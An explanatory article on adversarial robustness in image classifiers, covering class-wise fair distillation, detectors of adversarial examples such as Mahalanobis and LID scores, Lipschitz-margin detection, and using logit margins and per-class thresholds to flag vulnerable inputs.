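Robust distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger robust one, the teacher. The method in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reduces the robustness gaps between classes by adjusting how evenly each class's training labels spread probability across the classes.

*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied distillation without the original training data, using artificial images from a generator. It found that students have roughly the same strong and weak classes as their teachers, but with wider gaps between them. FERD therefore generates more images of the classes where the teacher's confidence margins under attack are lowest. With two classes whose average margins are –0.2 and 0.4, 65% of the images would be of the weaker class. FERD also creates attacked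 images that spread the teacher's probability over many wrong classes, so that the student learns to resist more than the most common confusions.

Li and colleagues report that, with the small network MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, the weakest class scored 15.1 points higher than with the best earlier method under a one-step attack. The gain was 2.7 points under PGD with 20 steps, 3.4 under an L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 6.4 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the strongest test of the four, so 6.4 points is the best figure for comparison with other defences. If the number of generated images is fixed, each extra image of a weak class means one fewer of a stronger class, so the stronger classes are the most likely to do worse.

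## Can a distance score detect attacks or flag vulnerable inputs?

Developers who can't make every class robust can try to detect inputs that an attacker has already altered, or unaltered inputs that a small perturbation would push into another class. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that these are different tasks. A short distance to the decision boundary directly shows that an input is vulnerable, but it is weak evidence of an attack because many ordinary inputs also lie near the boundary.

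In the example of three classes on a line, the boundary between A and B is at 1. An input at 1.1 gets the label B, whether it is an untouched input from B or an input from A that an attacker moved from 0.9. Its distance to the boundary is 0.1 in both cases. An attacker with a larger budget could also move the input to 1.8, close to the centre of B, where it would look more typical of B than many untouched inputs.

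### Traces in the pixels

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed detecting attacked digits by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. They reported that this sum was always higher for attacked digits than for ordinary ones, but warned against assuming that the test would work reliably in other settings.

The test suits the saliency-map attack because that attack sets a few pixels to full brightness. An isolated bright pixel on a black background differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so it adds 4 to the sum. But raising every pixel by 0.1 leaves the sum unchanged if no pixel reaches its maximum.

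The sum also depends on the digit's shape. A 1 drawn as a bar 2 pixels wide and 20 tall has a sum of 44, the length of its outline. An 8 with strokes of the same width, 20 pixels tall and 12 wide, has a sum of 124. Adding ten isolated bright pixels would raise the 1's sum to 84, still well below that of the unaltered 8. A detector doesn't have the original image, so it can't check whether the sum has gone up. Papernot and colleagues don't report any sums, so it's unclear how much the sums of real digits overlap.

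Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, looked for traces of attacks in ImageNet photographs. They rebuilt each image from its principal components, the patterns that account for most of its variation, and recorded how many components the network needed to reach its final answer and its confidence at that point. They trained each detector on these two numbers for one combination of attack and network, then tested it on all the combinations. On average, the detectors recognised attacked images 93.36% of the time. The attacks included the 2015 saliency map, but none was designed to evade the detector.

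### Distance to class centres and neighbours

Other detectors look at a network's internal features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre. (This is not the team that developed DAFA.) Their confidence score is

M(x) = max over classes c of –(f(x) – μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) – μ_c)

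Here f(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is its average over the training images of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features vary more. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a deviation of 4 in the first adds 16 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 0.64.

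The full method slightly changes the image to raise its score, which separates ordinary images from abnormal ones more clearly. It calculates the score this way at several layers, and a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images sets the weight of each layer.

A second family of detectors uses the nearest ordinary examples. The simplest version is the agreement score

a(x) = (number of the k nearest training images that have the predicted label) / k

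If a network labels an image "dog" but 18 of the 20 nearest training images are cats, the agreement between the network's label and those of the neighbours is at most 0.1. An attack could cause this, but so could the network mislabelling an ordinary image of a cat.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with another neighbour score, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses distances instead of labels. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

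LID(x) = –1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k) for i = 1 to k)

Nearest-neighbour distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a score of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high score means the neighbours all lie at similar distances, with hardly any close by. Attacked images tend to score higher than clean ones.

The comparison covered two network designs, three datasets and four attacks. Lee and colleagues trained the detectors on 10% of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. They report AUROC, the probability that a random clean image scores as more normal than a random attacked one, for which guessing gives 50%. These are the results, in percent, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

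| Attack | Mahalanobis, trained on this attack | Mahalanobis, trained on one-step attack | LID, trained on this attack | LID, trained on one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Repeated-step gradient sign | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.3 | 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 88.5 | 71.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |

Detection was nearly perfect for the gradient sign attacks and worse for the two attacks that search for small changes, probably because images from those two attacks keep more ordinary features. A third method, which combined the density of the features with the network's confidence, was trained on one-step images and scored only 16% on repeated-step images, which means it rated most of the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones.

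The Mahalanobis score may not depend on class distances to work. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a marginal version, which ignores the class labels and measures how unusual an image's features are overall. This version detected attacks as well as the one that uses class centres.

### Attackers who know of the detector

The four attacks in the table targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about a detector can look for an input that gets past both, so results like these don't show how well a detector would work against such an attacker. Papernot and colleagues had already noted that an earlier filter failed once an attacker treated the filter and the classifier as a single network. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors.

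*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a robust detector for changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier that is about as robust to changes of up to ε/2. In the simplest case, the detector is perfect, so it accepts every clean image and rejects every image that an attacker has pushed into a wrong class. To label an image that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is in range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

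Such a search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem is a useful check on claims about detectors. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, so those claims were probably overstated.

Classes that lie close together are hard to protect by detection too. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are within ε of each other, an attacker can turn one into the other, and no detector can reject the result without also rejecting an ordinary picture.

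### Using the boundary to detect attacks

An attack with a budget of ε always ends within ε of the boundary, because the original lies on the other side. A defender who rejects every input in that zone will catch every such attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, express this through the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits:

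margin after the attack ≤ cLε – margin before the attack

L is the network's Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope), and c is √2 for the L2 norm. If cL is 4, the attack budget is 0.5, and the original margin is 1, then the margin after the attack is at most 1.

The defender doesn't know the original margin, and L is usually too hard to calculate. Zhang and colleagues' simpler detector therefore runs its own attack on each incoming input, within the same budget. Let q be the input's margin and q′ the margin of the same predicted class after this test attack, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The detector estimates cL as (q – q′)/ε and flags the input if

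q + q′ ≤ cLε

With that estimate, the right-hand side equals q – q′, so the condition reduces to q′ ≤ 0. The detector flags an input exactly when the test attack makes another class score at least as high as the predicted one. It therefore detects vulnerable inputs, whether or not anyone has altered them. The second detector also uses a nearby point where the margin is high, but it flags all the same inputs and possibly others.

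The number of false alarms depends on how many clean inputs are vulnerable. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, the second detector flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training cut this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of successful attacks. On a large ImageNet network with a budget of only 0.1, Zhang and colleagues report catching every attack and flagging 3.6% of clean images. A$^2$D, a rival detector that measures how hard an input must be pushed to cross the boundary, caught 89.5% of attacks and flagged 11.2% of clean images.

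If one input in 1,000 is an attack, even a 3.6% false alarm rate would give a user about 36 false alarms for every attack caught. The formal guarantee also covers only some of the detections when the slope is estimated. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack within the budget, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections came with a guarantee.

### Ranking clean inputs by logit margin

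Flagging vulnerable inputs is useful even when no attack has taken place, for example to decide which predictions a person should check. The 2015 score A(X,t) was meant for this purpose, but it ignores the size of the logit gap. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the logit margin itself, which takes no computation beyond the prediction. They call a model margin-consistent if the margin ranks inputs in the same order as their distances to the boundary. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the margin separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones without error.

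They tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, nearly all with some form of adversarial training. For each of the 10,000 test images, they used an attack to estimate the L-infinity distance to the boundary. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs, if there are no ties.

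The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 models. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 models, labelled XU80 and DI0 in the paper. This table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. The false alarm rate is the share of robust images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the vulnerable ones:

| Model and score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
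| AD10, logit margin | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Mądry's defence, logit margin | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% |
| TRADES, logit margin | 0.74 | 94.6% | 30.9% |
| XU80, logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| XU80, learned score | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |
| DI0, logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| DI0, learned score | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |

Both exceptions were trained with methods meant to increase the distance between inputs and the boundary. XU80 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models, so a robust model isn't necessarily margin-consistent. For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the distance from the features, using 5,000 training images with estimated distances. This helped a great deal, but the false alarm rates remained high.

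The logit margin can stand in for distance only if a given change in the pixels moves the features by a similar amount for every image. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this holds approximately in most robust models, at least in the direction of the boundary. The method extends to ImageNet, where τ was between 0.63 and 0.78 for five models. But all these results show agreement only with distances estimated by an attack.

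A low margin can't identify altered images. In Ngnawé and colleagues' distance measurements on Mądry's defence, 99% of the attacked images had a margin of 0.06 or less. The threshold for flagging vulnerable images was 11.04, so it would flag these images along with thousands of clean ones. An attack that continued well past the boundary could end with a larger margin. The margin also doesn't show whether a prediction is correct, because a vulnerable image can lie on either side of the boundary.

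Two papers from 2026 extend the idea without repeating this test. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied margins to classifying lung-tissue slides. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these compare the logits with the network's features, not with distances in the input space. The drop on validation slides suggests that a developer should check the correlation on new data.

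*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examined whether perturbing an image provides information that its margin doesn't. Across 84 trained models, most of the images whose predicted class flipped had small margins. Adding measures of consistency under perturbation to the margin improved the AUROC for recognising correct predictions by only 0.003 on average. This supports using the margin as a warning sign that takes little compute, but whether a prediction flips is less informative than a ranking by distance.

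### One threshold for every class

A single distance threshold flags more inputs from classes that lie closer to the boundary. Xu and colleagues compared cats and cars in an adversarially trained network. Even a perfect detector of vulnerable inputs would flag 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars that this network labelled correctly.

These flags are correct, because the attack did change those labels. If a developer lowered the threshold for cats until it flagged only 30% of the correctly labelled ones, about 59% of the vulnerable cats among them would go unflagged. Equal flagging rates would hide the difference in robustness between classes. New thresholds also don't move the decision boundary, whereas class-specific training budgets do.

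Class-specific thresholds can help when the score's scale differs between classes. For the classes on a line, the logit gap grows by 4 per unit of distance from the boundary between A and B, and by 8 per unit from the boundary between B and C. At a distance of 0.5, the gap is therefore 2 for the first boundary and 4 for the second. A single threshold has to be 4 to catch every input within 0.5 of either boundary, but it then also flags inputs up to 1 away from the boundary between A and B.

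A developer could instead set a threshold for each predicted class, which would be 2 for A and 4 for B and C. B still needs the higher value because of its boundary with C. A threshold for each pair of classes, 2 for A and B and 4 for B and C, flags exactly the right inputs. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, these are the shares of ordinary inputs that each method flags:

| True class | Within 0.5 of a boundary | One threshold | Threshold per predicted class | Threshold per pair |
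|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 48% | 29% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 54% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Ngnawé and colleagues tested a correction of this kind for pairs of classes. They applied the distance formula for linear classifiers to the network's last layer, which gives the exact distance to the boundary in the feature space. This reduced false alarms from 30.9% to 25.7% for TRADES. For most other models the gain was smaller, and for some there was none. The correction covers only the last layer, so it can't remove differences between classes in how far a pixel change moves their features.

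They also examined the classes separately in two CIFAR-10 models. In the margin-consistent model, classes closer to the boundary had lower logit margins, and within every class, ranking images by logit margin agreed well with ranking them by distance to the boundary. In the other model, that agreement varied widely between classes. Adjusting thresholds can correct for differences in scale between classes, but not for a class where the margin ranks images in the wrong order.

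Setting many thresholds also takes a lot of data. A threshold that catches 95% of a class's vulnerable images depends on the few that are hardest to catch. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so those few are two or three images at most, and each pair of classes would have far fewer.

Class-specific thresholds are riskier for detecting attacks because the threshold must be chosen using the predicted class, which a successful attack changes. A lenient threshold for "cat", meant to reduce false alarms on ordinary cat images, would also let through more images of other classes that an attacker has altered to be classified as "cat".
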